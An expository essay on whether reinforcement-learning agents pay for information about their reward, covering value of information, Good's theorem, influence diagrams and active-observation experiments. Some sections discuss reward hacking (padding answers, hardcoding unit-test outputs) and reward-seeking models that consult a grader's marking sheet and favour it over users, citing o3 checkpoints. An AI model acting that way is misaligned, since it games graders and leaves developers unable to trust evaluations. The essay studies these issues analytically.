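# Do AI agents seek out information about their reward?

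## The question and the terms it needs

Many animals, including people, prefer to learn early whether they will get a reward, even when knowing cannot change the outcome. Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015), in *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*, found that monkeys gave up water to learn the result of a gamble early. According to the University of Rochester, the monkeys accepted winnings up to 25 percent smaller. Hayden compared their choice to one between two lottery tickets that pay out at the same time, one that the buyer can scratch off immediately and one whose drawing is after the evening news.

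Artificial agents also learn from reward. Engineers train game-playing programs, robots and language models with reinforcement learning, a family of methods that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Would an agent trained this way also give up part of its reward to learn early whether the rest is coming? Answering this first requires defining what "reward" means inside such an agent, which is less obvious than it sounds. The answer then depends largely on what the information is about.

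### Agents, policies and returns

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic set-up as a loop. An agent acts on an environment, which might be a board game, a building or a computer with files on it. The environment sends back an observation, such as a picture of a room or the text of a file. The agent updates its internal state (roughly, its memory) and acts again. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent has observed to what it does. Writing $z_t$ for the internal state at time $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $o_t$ for the observation, the loop is

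$$a_t = \pi(z_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = SU(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $SU$ is the rule for updating the state. In most current agents $\pi$ is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters.

Reward is the number that a training process assigns to behaviour and uses to adjust the agent. It can come many times in the course of one task, and the training aims at the total, which researchers call the return. Often they count later rewards for less. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, write the quantity to maximise as

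$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} R_t\right],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything that chance decides, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 at the third step adds 8.1 to the return. Discounting concerns when the reward arrives. The formula has no term for when the agent learns of it.

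In many tasks the agent observes only part of the environment, as when a card player sees only their own hand. This is called partial observation, which is what "PO" stands for in Sinha and Mahajan's title. The policy can then use the whole history of observations and actions, or a summary of it. The classic summary is the belief state, which gives the probability of each possible hidden state given everything the agent has seen and done. If a prize is in one of two boxes and the agent has no idea which, its belief state assigns a probability of one half to each box. Once the agent looks inside one of them, the probability becomes one for the box with the prize and zero for the other.

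An agent has something to look for only if it can't already observe everything relevant. Such an agent may come across a reward-predictive signal, which is anything observable that is statistically related to future reward. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, 2009), a study of monkeys, uses nearly the same definition, a cue that is available before the reward and depends statistically on it. An observing action is one whose only direct effect is to reveal such a signal, such as lifting the lid of a box or opening a file. The agent often has to give something up to take it.

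### Where the reward goes

Reward does not appear in the formula for the policy. In Murphy's loop and in Sinha and Mahajan's model alike, the policy works from past observations and actions, and the reward enters only into the quantity that training tries to raise. One of the simplest training algorithms, REINFORCE, makes the division plain. The agent acts, the training program adds up the rewards to get the return $G$, and then the program changes the policy's parameters $\theta$:

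$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid z).$$

The gradient term is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the action just taken more likely in that state. The small constant $\alpha$ and the return $G$ set how far the parameters move. Over many rounds, actions with high returns become more common. But $G$ is used in the update, and the network that chose the action doesn't have to receive it. After training ends, there may be no $G$, and the agent keeps using the parameters it has.

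Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* concludes from this that there is no general reason to expect an agent trained with reward to want reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, which were presumably about trash and cans rather than the button. On this account, reward shapes the policy during training, but whether the policy comes to represent reward, let alone pursue it, depends on what the training happened to strengthen. The essay covers only model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE. It also leaves open what happens when training starts from a language model, which is a large gap because a language model has absorbed a great deal of human writing about reward before it is ever rewarded.

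By contrast, *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) states that a reinforcement learning agent can always observe its reward signal, even when the rest of the environment is partly hidden. Much of the difference seems to come from what "agent" means. If the agent includes the learning algorithm, then the reward reaches it. In Murphy's own diagram, the agent even computes the reward and stores it with the observations and actions for later learning. The policy, which chooses whether to look, is narrower than the agent in this sense. Some designers do pass the latest reward to the policy as another observation, so this is worth checking for any given experiment.

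### Rewards for language models

A language model is first trained to predict text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a large model that has had only this training the start of a sentence about the president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies the name and then continues with fragments of web text. A model that has also gone through the later stages of training answers in two sentences and stops.

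Lambert's book is about one of those later stages. Developers begin with a model that can already follow questions. They collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how good an output is. Then the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to favour higher-scoring answers. A newer method replaces the reward model with a check that a computer can carry out, such as comparing the model's answer to a sum with the known answer, or running unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a piece of code works. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

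A grader is whatever scores a model's output in training or testing, such as unit tests, a reward model or a human rater. Graders only approximate what the designers want. Lambert describes the reward signal from human feedback as "at best a proxy objective" and warns that optimising too much against it goes wrong. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For instance, a language model can pad its answers if the reward model is biased towards long ones, or pass unit tests by writing a program that contains the expected outputs and computes nothing.

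### Three things an agent could find out

Some signals show which action leads to more reward. A bird that inspects two trees before settling in one loses feeding time but may eat better as a result. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of information-seeking instrumental. Information is instrumental when it can change a later choice and so raise expected reward.

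Other signals predict an outcome that can no longer be changed. The monkeys gave something up to get these signals. In the usual laboratory task, as Ajuwon and colleagues describe it, an animal picks one of two options, waits for perhaps ten seconds, and then gets either a reward or little or nothing. One option immediately produces a cue that matches the outcome, while the other produces cues that carry no information about it. The information is called non-instrumental because the animal cannot use it to affect the outcome. The label applies only to the task, but Ajuwon and colleagues think wanting such information is probably useful in the animal's wider life, because it gives the animal a fuller picture of the world and helps with later problems.

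An agent could also find out how the process that scores it works, such as which tests a grader runs, which outputs a reward model scores highly, or what is on a rater's marking sheet. This is worth separating from other hidden facts about the environment, such as the location of fruit, because somebody built the grader to stand in for something they wanted. An agent that learns how the grader works may learn where its scores differ from what they wanted. Formally, one could still treat both kinds of information as hidden parts of the environment, since both can affect which action earns the most reward.

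An agent seeks any of this information when it takes an observing action even though a less demanding option is available. It need not feel curious. Ajuwon and colleagues point out that nobody can examine that feeling in animals either, and researchers who study animals also rely on the choices they make.

### Two boxes and a lamp

One small example can illustrate all three. A prize worth 10 is in one of two boxes, with equal chance, and the other box is empty. A lamp shows which box has the prize, but switching it on reduces the agent's reward by $c$.

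In case A, the agent decides whether to use the lamp and then chooses a box. It gets 10 if the prize is inside and 0 if not, minus $c$ if it used the lamp.

In case B, somebody has already assigned the agent a box, and it cannot swap. It may still give up $c$ for the lamp, which lets it learn whether it will get 10 or 0 a little before the box opens, when it would find out anyway.

In case C the task is to open the box that holds the prize, and the task description correctly identifies that box. But a judge scores the agent using a sheet that names one of the two boxes. The agent gets 10 for opening the named box, whatever is inside, and 0 for opening the other. The sheet names the prize's box 80% of the time and the empty box 20% of the time. The agent can read the sheet before choosing, at price $c$.

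Requiring an agent to give up $c$ to look makes its preference for the information measurable. The highest $c$ at which it still looks measures how much it will give up for the information, much as the amount of water the monkeys gave up did for them.

### What changes once an agent knows how it will score

Case C bears most directly on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. An intent-aligned agent opens the box with the prize, whichever box the sheet names, while a reward-seeking agent opens the box it believes the sheet names. Both terms come from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader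 and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It treats reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, since the same model might reason about graders when it writes code but not when it chats.

Before the reward-seeking agent reads the sheet, its best guess is the box with the prize. It opens that box every time, so an observer could not tell it from an intent-aligned agent. After reading the sheet, it still chooses the same box as the intent-aligned agent on four tasks in five, but on the fifth it opens the empty box. The difference can therefore show in the agent's behavior only after it learns about the grader. This is why it matters whether agents seek that information unprompted, and what they will give up to get it.

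An intent-aligned agent could reasonably look at the sheet when a request is vague, because the way somebody plans to judge the result is decent evidence of what they want. Højmark and colleagues had to deal with this possibility in their measurements, since a model that believes a grader favours some coding style may infer that users like the style too, and adopt it for their sake. Case C rules out this reason for looking at the sheet, because the task states outright which box to open. Real tasks are seldom so clear, so when a model searches for its grader, it will often be hard to tell why from the search alone.

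Reward-seeking is a practical worry for Højmark and colleagues because a competent reward-seeker can score as well as an intent-aligned model. Alignment tests have graders too, so developers learn less from a good result. It is also unclear what such a model does when no grader is present, or when the grader can no longer affect anything the model pursues. In their experiments, checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model (copies saved at different points in its training) often sided with the grader over users and developers, although these came from a training run without safety training. More training is the usual remedy for bad behaviour, but here it might not remove the cause. If developers penalise a reward-seeking model for opening the empty box, it may learn only that judges in that sort of task have started to check.

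## What information about reward is worth to an agent

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, gives the most an agent should pay to look at information about its reward if reward is all it wants. Researchers can compare this figure with the most the agent will actually pay.

### The formula, and the solution of case A

The value of information is the expected payoff of choosing after seeing a signal minus the expected payoff of choosing before it, with the best choice made in each case. It does not count the signal's price. If $S$ is the signal, $s$ one of its possible readings, $a$ an action and $R$ the reward, then

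$$V(S) = \sum_s P(s)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[R \mid a, s] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[R \mid a].$$

In the left-hand term, the agent picks the best action for each reading and the sum averages over the readings, whereas in the right-hand term it must use one action for all of them. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) use the same definition in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* and trace it to a 1966 paper by Howard. Their simplest example is an agent that earns 1 for matching a random bit. It always succeeds if it sees the bit and succeeds half the time if it doesn't, so seeing the bit is worth 0.5.

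Case A has the same structure, with a prize of 10 in one of two boxes and a lamp that costs $c$. Without the lamp, either box gives an expected payoff of 5. With a lamp that is always right, the agent gets 10 every time, so the lamp is worth $10 - 5 = 5$.

Now suppose the lamp points to the correct box with probability $q$, where $q$ is at least one half. The best the agent can do is open the box that the lamp indicates, which pays $10q$ on average. The lamp is therefore worth $10q - 5$. At $q = 0.8$ that is 3, and at $q = 0.5$ it is zero, since the agent might as well toss a coin. (A lamp that is always wrong is worth 5 again, because the agent can open the other box.)

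The agent should turn on the lamp whenever $c$, the reward it gives up to do so, is below this value. At $q = 0.8$, it averages 5 with the lamp off. Turning the lamp on raises that average to 6 if $c = 2$ but lowers it to 4 if $c = 4$.

*Efficient Value of Information Computation*, a 2013 paper on influence diagrams, notes that the difference in expected payoffs is technically only an approximation to the value of information. The difference equals the most reward worth giving up for the information if every unit of reward counts the same, however much the agent already has. A risk-averse agent that maximises the expected square root of its payoff would give up as much as 7.5 for the perfect lamp, because it values a certain 2.5 as much as an even chance of 10 or nothing. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the expected return itself, so the difference is exact in that case.

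### Free information and the ideal chooser

The values above are all zero or more. This is always true for an ideal chooser, meaning an agent that takes the action with the highest expected utility and revises its probabilities correctly when it learns something. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the agent, and in the box example it is the reward. I. J. Good published a proof in 1967. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* gives a version that depends on the order of two operations, adding up and taking a maximum.

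Let $f(a,s) = P(s)\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid a,s]$ be the amount that reading $s$ contributes to the expected payoff of action $a$. For the lamp that is right 80% of the time, the contributions are:

| | Lamp shows left | Lamp shows right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open left box | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Open right box | 1 | 4 | 5 |

An agent without the lamp has to pick a whole row, and the best row adds up to 5. An agent with the lamp picks the larger number in each column, which gives 8. The largest number in a column is never smaller than the number in that column from any given row, including the best row. Adding up the columns gives

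$$\sum_s \max_a f(a,s) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_s f(a,s),$$

which is the theorem. Put less formally, an agent that has seen the lamp can still do whatever it would have done without it.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Someone betting on a horse, for example, may know only that the champion jockey will ride it, or may know much more, and each body of evidence gives its own probability that the horse will win. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces answers like Good's to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

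A related result compares one signal with another. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, discusses a definition of when one experiment, meaning anything that produces a signal, is more informative than another. It is more informative if any level of risk attainable with the other is also attainable with it, whatever the risks are. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, proved that this definition agrees with a second way of comparing experiments, even when they have infinitely many possible outcomes. The less informative signal is also one that can be produced by adding noise to the more informative one. An agent with a perfect lamp could turn it into the 80% lamp by reporting the opposite of its reading one time in five, so the perfect lamp is at least as good for any task, whatever its payoffs. A lamp that lights up at random is the extreme case of added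 noise, and comparing any other lamp with it gives Good's theorem again.

### Signals that predict reward but are worth nothing

The inequality becomes an equality when the same action is best whatever the signal is. This can happen even when the signal gives the agent new information about reward.

Suppose the agent has good reason to think the prize is in the left box, with probability 0.8, and the lamp is correct 70% of the time. The probability for the left box rises to about 0.90 if the lamp shows left and falls to about 0.63 if it shows right. The agent's expected reward moves from 8 to 9.0 or 6.3, so the lamp is a reward-predictive signal. But the left box is the better choice either way, so the lamp is worth nothing to the agent. It would be worth something only if it were correct more than 80% of the time, because only then could it change which box is the better choice.

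A signal is therefore worth something only to an agent that would act differently on seeing it. The formula assumes that the agent makes the best use of the signal, but a trained policy may not. If a policy opens the left box whatever the lamp shows, even a perfect lamp is worthless to it, and anything it pays for the lamp is lost. An agent that learns by trial and error can keep such a policy for some time, because paying for the lamp brings no benefit until the agent also acts on what it shows.

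Experimenters can test whether an agent uses a signal by changing what the signal shows and seeing whether the agent's later choice changes. If the agent keeps giving something up to see a signal that never affects what it does, the value of information cannot explain why.

### When looking makes things worse

Good's theorem is about free information. If getting the signal means giving up $c$ units of reward, the agent gains $V(S) - c$, which is negative when $c$ is greater than $V(S)$. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, observes that nobody thinks you have to read every review before you buy a vacuum cleaner. Losses from delay are easy to miss. With a discount factor of 0.9, if using a lamp takes one step and has no other drawback, the value of the later prize falls from 10 to 9, so $c = 1$.

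Checking something can also change it. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When asked at the end whether he is sure it's dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check. In an example from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography can first find out who the villain is. The reader would enjoy the novel more than the biography, but not if they already knew the villain.

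Looking can leave the agent worse off if other people react when they see it look. Suppose whoever fills the boxes in case A puts in a prize of 10 if the lamp is off, but only 4 after seeing the agent light it. The agent then gets a certain 4 if it looks, but an expected 5 if it doesn't. Everitt, Fox and colleagues note more generally that an adversary may behave more cautiously on learning that an agent has more information. Good's proof does not cover such cases because it uses the same payoffs whether or not the agent looks.

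More surprisingly, a mere prediction can have this effect. In one case from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reliable predictor has already put money in one of two boxes, and the agent may take only one. If she expected the agent to look out of the window to check for rain, she put $1 in the black box. If not, she put $2 in the white box. The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box, for an expected $1. If it does look, it becomes confident that she foresaw this, so it takes the black box. But by the odds it gave before looking, the black box is worth only 50 cents on average. An agent that treats the contents as already settled and beyond its influence should therefore decline to look, even though looking is free.

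This example is part of a dispute about where the theorem holds. Skyrms argues that it can fail for evidential decision theory, which counts an agent's own choice as evidence about the state of the world. He uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which a clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 only if a good predictor expected the agent to take the opaque box alone. An evidential agent may refuse a free peek into the opaque box, because after peeking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. Skyrms thinks the theorem survives in causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice can bring about. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls his argument unconvincing and offers the window case against it. The problem in that case seems fairly specific, since the agent learns something from the fact that it looked,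 besides what the weather is, and Good's sum runs only over the weather.

The theorem also assumes that the agent expects to learn correctly and then to choose well by its current standards. Ulysses expected the sirens' song to make him stop believing that the rocks were dangerous, so he had good reason not to hear it, and to have himself restrained in case he did. Skyrms also imagines a compulsive loser, who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst available action.

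Even a modest doubt that it will interpret information correctly can give an agent reason to avoid it. In an example from Neth, horses A and B are equally likely to win a race. A winning bet pays $1 and a losing one costs $2, so it is best not to bet. Now suppose the agent can get a free weather forecast, and A has a three-quarters chance of winning in rain and B has the same chance in sunshine. Betting on the favoured horse gains 25 cents on average. But if the agent misreads the forecast and backs the other horse, it loses $1.25 on average. If the probability of this mistake is $\varepsilon$, the forecast is worth $0.25 - 1.5\varepsilon$, so an agent that thinks it has more than a one-in-six chance of misreading the forecast should ignore it.

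Some decision theorists take it as a sign that a decision theory is wrong if it recommends refusing free information. *Can free evidence be bad?* describes how this creates a conflict for agents with imprecise beliefs, because Good's theorem does not extend to them under the plausible existing decision theories. Neth replies that even expected utility theory recommends refusing free information when an agent is unsure how it will update. This reply is especially relevant to trained agents, because training algorithms do not guarantee that a policy revises its probabilities correctly, or that it has probabilities at all.

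Neth adds in a note that the theorem does not hold when one person decides whether someone else should learn something. So a developer whose aims differ from an AI system's may be better off if the system knows less.

### Decisions as graphs

Calculating $V(S)$ requires every probability and payoff, but often only the structure of a task is known, meaning which variables affect which. A causal influence diagram represents that structure as a graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to what it directly affects. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the three kinds of node: chance variables for the environment, decisions for what the agent does, and utilities for what it is trying to increase. An arrow from a variable into a decision is an information link, meaning the agent knows that variable when it decides.

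Case A looks like this before the agent gets to use the lamp:

$$\text{Lamp} \leftarrow \text{Prize} \rightarrow \text{Reward} \leftarrow \text{Choice}$$

The prize's location affects both what the lamp shows and what the agent earns. The agent's choice affects only what it earns.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a test for whether a variable $X$ can have positive value of information for a decision $D$. It applies to variables that the decision does not itself affect. The procedure is to add an arrow from $X$ to $D$, as though the agent could see $X$, and check whether $X$ still carries news about the utilities that $D$ can affect once the decision and everything else the agent observes are known. There is no such news if

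$$X \perp U^D \mid (\mathrm{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\},$$

where $U^D$ stands for the utilities downstream of $D$, and $\mathrm{Pa}^D$ for the variables with arrows into $D$, that is, what the agent observes. The symbol $\perp$ stands for d-separation, which means that every path between the two sides is closed.

Whether a path is open depends on the nodes along it. In a chain such as $X \rightarrow W \rightarrow Y$, or a fork such as $X \leftarrow W \rightarrow Y$, knowing $W$ closes the path. For instance, if the agent has already seen where the prize is, the lamp gives it no further information. In a collider, $X \rightarrow W \leftarrow Y$, the path is closed until $W$, or something that $W$ affects, is known.

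The value of a signal depends on what else the agent knows, so a useless signal can become valuable once the agent observes a collider, a variable that two others both affect. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and sets the lamp to green if the prize is on the left and the coin came up heads, or if the prize is on the right and the coin came up tails. Otherwise the lamp is red. Neither the colour nor the coin alone gives any information about where the prize is. But an agent that has seen the colour can work out from the coin which box holds the prize, so seeing the coin is then worth 5.

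Everitt and colleagues prove that the criterion is complete for a single decision. A variable with no open path has zero value whatever the numbers are, and a variable with an open path has positive value for some choice of numbers. Its value in an actual task may still be zero. For example, the 70% lamp has an open path but is worthless to an agent that is already 80% sure. The graph also doesn't show how much a signal is worth, so it can't be used to decide whether the signal is worth what the agent must give up to get it.

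Case A contains two decisions, whether to light the lamp and which box to open, but it is simple enough that we can value the lamp for the choice of box and then compare the result with $c$. For longer tasks, van Merwijk and colleagues prove a version of the criterion that covers several decisions. It removes useless information links one at a time, because removing one can make another useless, and it requires the agent to remember what matters from earlier steps. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) studies agents that forget such things and proves part of what a complete criterion would need. Trained agents with limited memory may well fall into this unfinished part of the theory.

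### The three cases as graphs

In case A, the path from the lamp to the reward runs through the prize's location. The agent can't see the location, so the path is open. The choice of box also affects the reward, so the lamp can have positive value, which agrees with the direct calculation.

In case B, somebody has already assigned the agent its box. The lamp still gives information about the reward, but no decision the agent makes after seeing it can affect the reward. Since no utility is downstream of the decision, $U^D$ is empty and the value of seeing the lamp is zero for any prize, any odds and any lamp. An agent that wanted only reward would give up nothing to see it, unlike the monkeys that gave up water for early information. Whether reinforcement learning produces the monkeys' preference in artificial agents is a separate question, since an actual agent need not be ideal.

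In case C the judge's sheet, which usually names the prize's box, stands between the prize and the reward:

$$\text{Prize} \rightarrow \text{Sheet} \rightarrow \text{Reward} \leftarrow \text{Choice}$$

An arrow leads directly from the sheet to the reward, so nothing between them can block the path. The sheet can therefore be valuable to an agent that wants reward, even though the task description already gives the prize's location.

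For an intent-aligned agent, utility depends on the prize and the choice, and there is no arrow from the sheet to the utility node. The only path between them runs back through the prize's location. The agent already knows the location, which blocks that path, so the sheet is worth nothing to it.

So the same sheet in the same task has value for only one of the two agents. We can't tell from the graph which of them a training process has produced. Putting reward at the utility node shows which information an optimal policy for that reward could use, but a trained policy may not be optimal or may pursue something else. Whether training would favour agents that learn how they are scored depends on how often the judge's sheet and the prize don't match, and on how much effort it takes to read the sheet.

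## Artificial agents that learn to pay for useful observations

A perfect lamp in case A is worth 5, but an agent doesn't know this when training starts. It has to learn what the lamp shows and that following it increases reward. A learning algorithm and a trained policy may both pay for information, but for different reasons. The algorithm may pay to see the reward until it has learned enough, because it can't improve a policy without knowing how well the policy did. The trained policy may pay for a signal, such as the lamp, because it will use the signal later in the same episode (one complete run of a task), and it has this reason again every time somebody moves the prize.

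### Paying to see the reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the training program sees every reward for free, which is unrealistic if each reward comes from an expensive medical test or a person's judgement. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that receive a reward for every action but see it only if they pay a query cost $c$. Unseen rewards still count towards the agent's total.

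The simplest setting is a bandit, a row of $K$ slot-machine arms with fixed average payouts that the agent doesn't know. It pulls one arm in each of $n$ rounds. Its regret is how much worse it does, on average, than an agent that always pulls the best arm and never pays to look:

$$\text{Regret}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} (\mu^* - R_t + c\,Q_t)\right].$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average payout of the best arm, $R_t$ is the reward in round $t$, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the agent pays to see that reward and 0 if not. The agent learns about the arms only in rounds when it pays, and it loses $c$ in each of those rounds.

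The best strategy is to pay to observe for some number of rounds and then stop for good. If looking isn't worth $c$ now, it won't be worth $c$ in the next round either, because the agent will know no more than before and will have fewer rounds left in which to use what it learns. Deciding when to stop is hard. For arms whose reward is either 0 or 1, one could find the exact answer by working backwards from the last round through every possible state of knowledge, but the number of states grows as $n^{2K}$. One of the experiments has 6 arms and 10,000 rounds, which gives on the order of $10^{48}$ states.

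The usual shortcuts don't work well. Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method, draws a guess about the payouts from the agent's current beliefs and pulls whichever arm would be best if the guess were true. This gives no guidance on when to pay, because under any guess, seeing the reward is worse than not seeing it by exactly $c$. A greedy rule, which pays only if the next observation alone is worth the price, tends to stop paying too early, because one observation rarely changes which arm looks best.

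The greedy rule values lamps one at a time, so an agent following it never buys lamps that are useful only together. In the two-box example, a lamp that is right 70% of the time is worth nothing to an agent that is already 80% sure of the left box. But two such lamps that err independently are together worth 0.26, because the right box becomes the better choice if both lamps point to it.

Having to pay for observations also makes worst-case regret grow faster over $n$ rounds, as $n^{2/3}$ rather than the $n^{1/2}$ of an ordinary bandit. For 10,000 rounds, that is about 464 rather than 100, ignoring constants. Two nearly equal arms are hard to tell apart, but an ordinary bandit agent loses little while it tries, since the worse arm gives almost as much reward as the better one. Here the agent loses $c$ on every comparison, however close the arms are.

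Krueger and colleagues propose a rule of thumb called the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates $\hat m$, the number of looks in a row that it would take for the second-best arm to catch up with the apparent best arm, $\hat\imath$. It pays only if

$$c\,\hat m < \alpha\,\widehat{\text{Regret}}_n(\hat\imath).$$

The left side is roughly the query cost of changing the agent's mind. The right side is the regret it expects from sticking with its current favourite for all remaining rounds, multiplied by an adjustable constant $\alpha$. In simulations with query costs of 2 and 50, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more robust to changes in the cost. Some of the alternatives ignore the query cost, and these did badly at one of the two costs.

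In tasks with several steps, some rewards aren't worth observing even if the agent knows nothing about them. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so learning how good that position is can't improve any move. In one test environment, a corridor that forks near the end, only the two final states are worth querying. Methods that estimated the value of information for each state did best there because they didn't query the unavoidable states. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the far end, the same methods earned more reward, but query costs left them with a lower net return. A method that simulated a few simple querying rules and picked the best did better. When queries were expensive, never querying also did very well in the chain.

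These simulations were small, and the paper describes the work as preliminary. They also don't show that training makes an agent seek information about its reward, because the designers wrote the rule for paying for observations into the algorithm.

### Rewards that are visible only sometimes

It is a simplification to assume that an agent can always observe its reward for a fixed penalty. The person who scores a robot may have left the room, or a sensor's battery may be flat. In 2024, Parisi and colleagues proposed the monitored Markov decision process to model such situations. (A plain Markov decision process is the standard model of an environment in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action.) *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that earlier frameworks were too simple for this purpose. In active reinforcement learning,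 for example, the agent can always see the reward if it accepts the penalty.

The monitored version adds a second process, called the monitor. The environment still produces the reward, but the monitor determines whether the agent sees it. The monitor has its own state, which might include the battery's charge or the location of a human expert. It can also give the agent a separate reward, often a negative one that serves as a penalty for observing the environment's reward. When the monitor hides the environment's reward, the agent receives a blank and doesn't learn what its action earned. A zero would mean that the action earned nothing.

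In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can press a button to turn monitoring on or off. While monitoring is on, the agent sees its rewards but also loses some reward. The best policy is to walk to the rightmost cell with monitoring off and collect the reward there without seeing it. An agent that doesn't yet know where the reward is may need the button, but one that has learned the task should leave it alone. If a fully trained agent still pressed it, that would suggest habit or remaining uncertainty.

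An early method for these problems keeps a table of estimated rewards and uses the estimates wherever the real rewards are missing. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) points out that this method is limited because the agent has to see the reward for every combination of state and action. The paper instead uses function approximation, which estimates rewards in new situations from similar ones the agent has already seen. The better these estimates are, the less reason the algorithm has to accept a penalty to observe the actual reward.

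### An arm that pays badly and reveals the best one

A policy can learn to give up reward for information only if it can remember the information and act on it. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent neural network, whose internal state carries over from one step to the next and serves as memory. The network's inputs included its last action and last reward. This is one of the designs in which both the policy and the training program receive the reward.

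One task was a bandit with eleven arms and five pulls per episode. Among the first ten arms, one target arm gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1 each. The target changed at random between episodes. The eleventh arm gave a reward of one tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.2 meant that arm 2 was the target. Its reward was never more than 1 and averaged 0.55, while an arm picked at random from the first ten averaged 1.4. An agent that pulled the eleventh arm first therefore gave up an average of 0.85 on that pull.

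The four pulls that follow more than make up for this. An agent that uses the eleventh arm to identify the target and then pulls the target four times gets $0.55 + 4 \times 5 = 20.55$ on average. An agent that tries the ordinary arms one after another and stays with the target once it finds it averages 11, and one that pulls a single ordinary arm five times averages 7.

The trained network learned the best strategy, which was to pull the eleventh arm once and then pull the target for the rest of the episode. Wang and colleagues had frozen its parameters before the test, so the network was using the eleventh arm's reading through its memory, without further training. Thompson sampling never used the eleventh arm, even when it started with the correct probabilities. It pulls an arm only if that arm would be best under some guess about the payouts, and the eleventh arm is not best under any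 guess.

The network can only remember rewards it receives as input. When Wang and colleagues removed the last reward from the network's inputs, performance on their bandit tasks fell to chance. In the eleven-arm task, the payout itself carries the useful information, so a network that doesn't receive its reward as input can't get that information.

The result shows that training can produce such a policy, but not how reliably. Wang and colleagues' bandit graphs average the best five of a hundred runs with different training settings. The informative arm was also in the same place in every episode, so the network could learn its position during training and didn't have to work out where to find useful information in an unfamiliar task.

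They cite Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka's monkeys as an example of animals that give up reward for information. The comparison is loose because the monkeys couldn't use what they learned, whereas the network used its reading on each of the next four pulls.

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) uses a more extreme version, in which one extra action gives no reward but reveals which arm does. Its agents choose actions partly by how much they expect to learn about a target specified by the designer. Agents sought out the revealing action when this target included both the values of actions and predictions of what they would observe. In a longer task with a revealing state, such an agent learned the best policy in about the same number of episodes regardless of the number of states. The designers built in the search for information, as in active reinforcement learning, whereas Wang and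 colleagues' network learned it from reward alone.

### Paying to know where you are

Sometimes the information an agent can pay for is its own current state. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020), the agent chooses at each step which action to take and whether to pay to measure the resulting state. The paper compares this to a doctor deciding which tests to order for a patient. If the agent doesn't measure, it guesses the new state using a model of the environment built from earlier measurements. It receives the reward whether or not it measures.

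The researchers compared this agent with Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for each action in each state. In this comparison, Q-learning had to measure after every step. The table gives the rewards, penalties for measuring, and averages for two of the tasks: crossing a frozen lake with holes in the ice, and driving a taxi to pick up and deliver passengers.

| | Frozen lake | Taxi |
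|---|---|---|
| Reward for success | 1 | 20 |
| Reward for each step | 0 | −1 |
| Price of a measurement | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning: steps, all measured | 13.99 | 14.83 |
| Agent that chooses: steps | 18.52 | 15.30 |
| Agent that chooses: measurements | 10.50 | 12.13 |

In the lake task, the agent made about a quarter fewer measurements than Q-learning and took about a third more steps. This saved it roughly 0.035 per episode, where the reward was 1. In the taxi task, it saved about 0.03 on measurements but lost about 0.47 by taking an extra half a step. Bellinger and colleagues report that their agent gets a higher net reward than Q-learning, but the taxi averages don't obviously support that.

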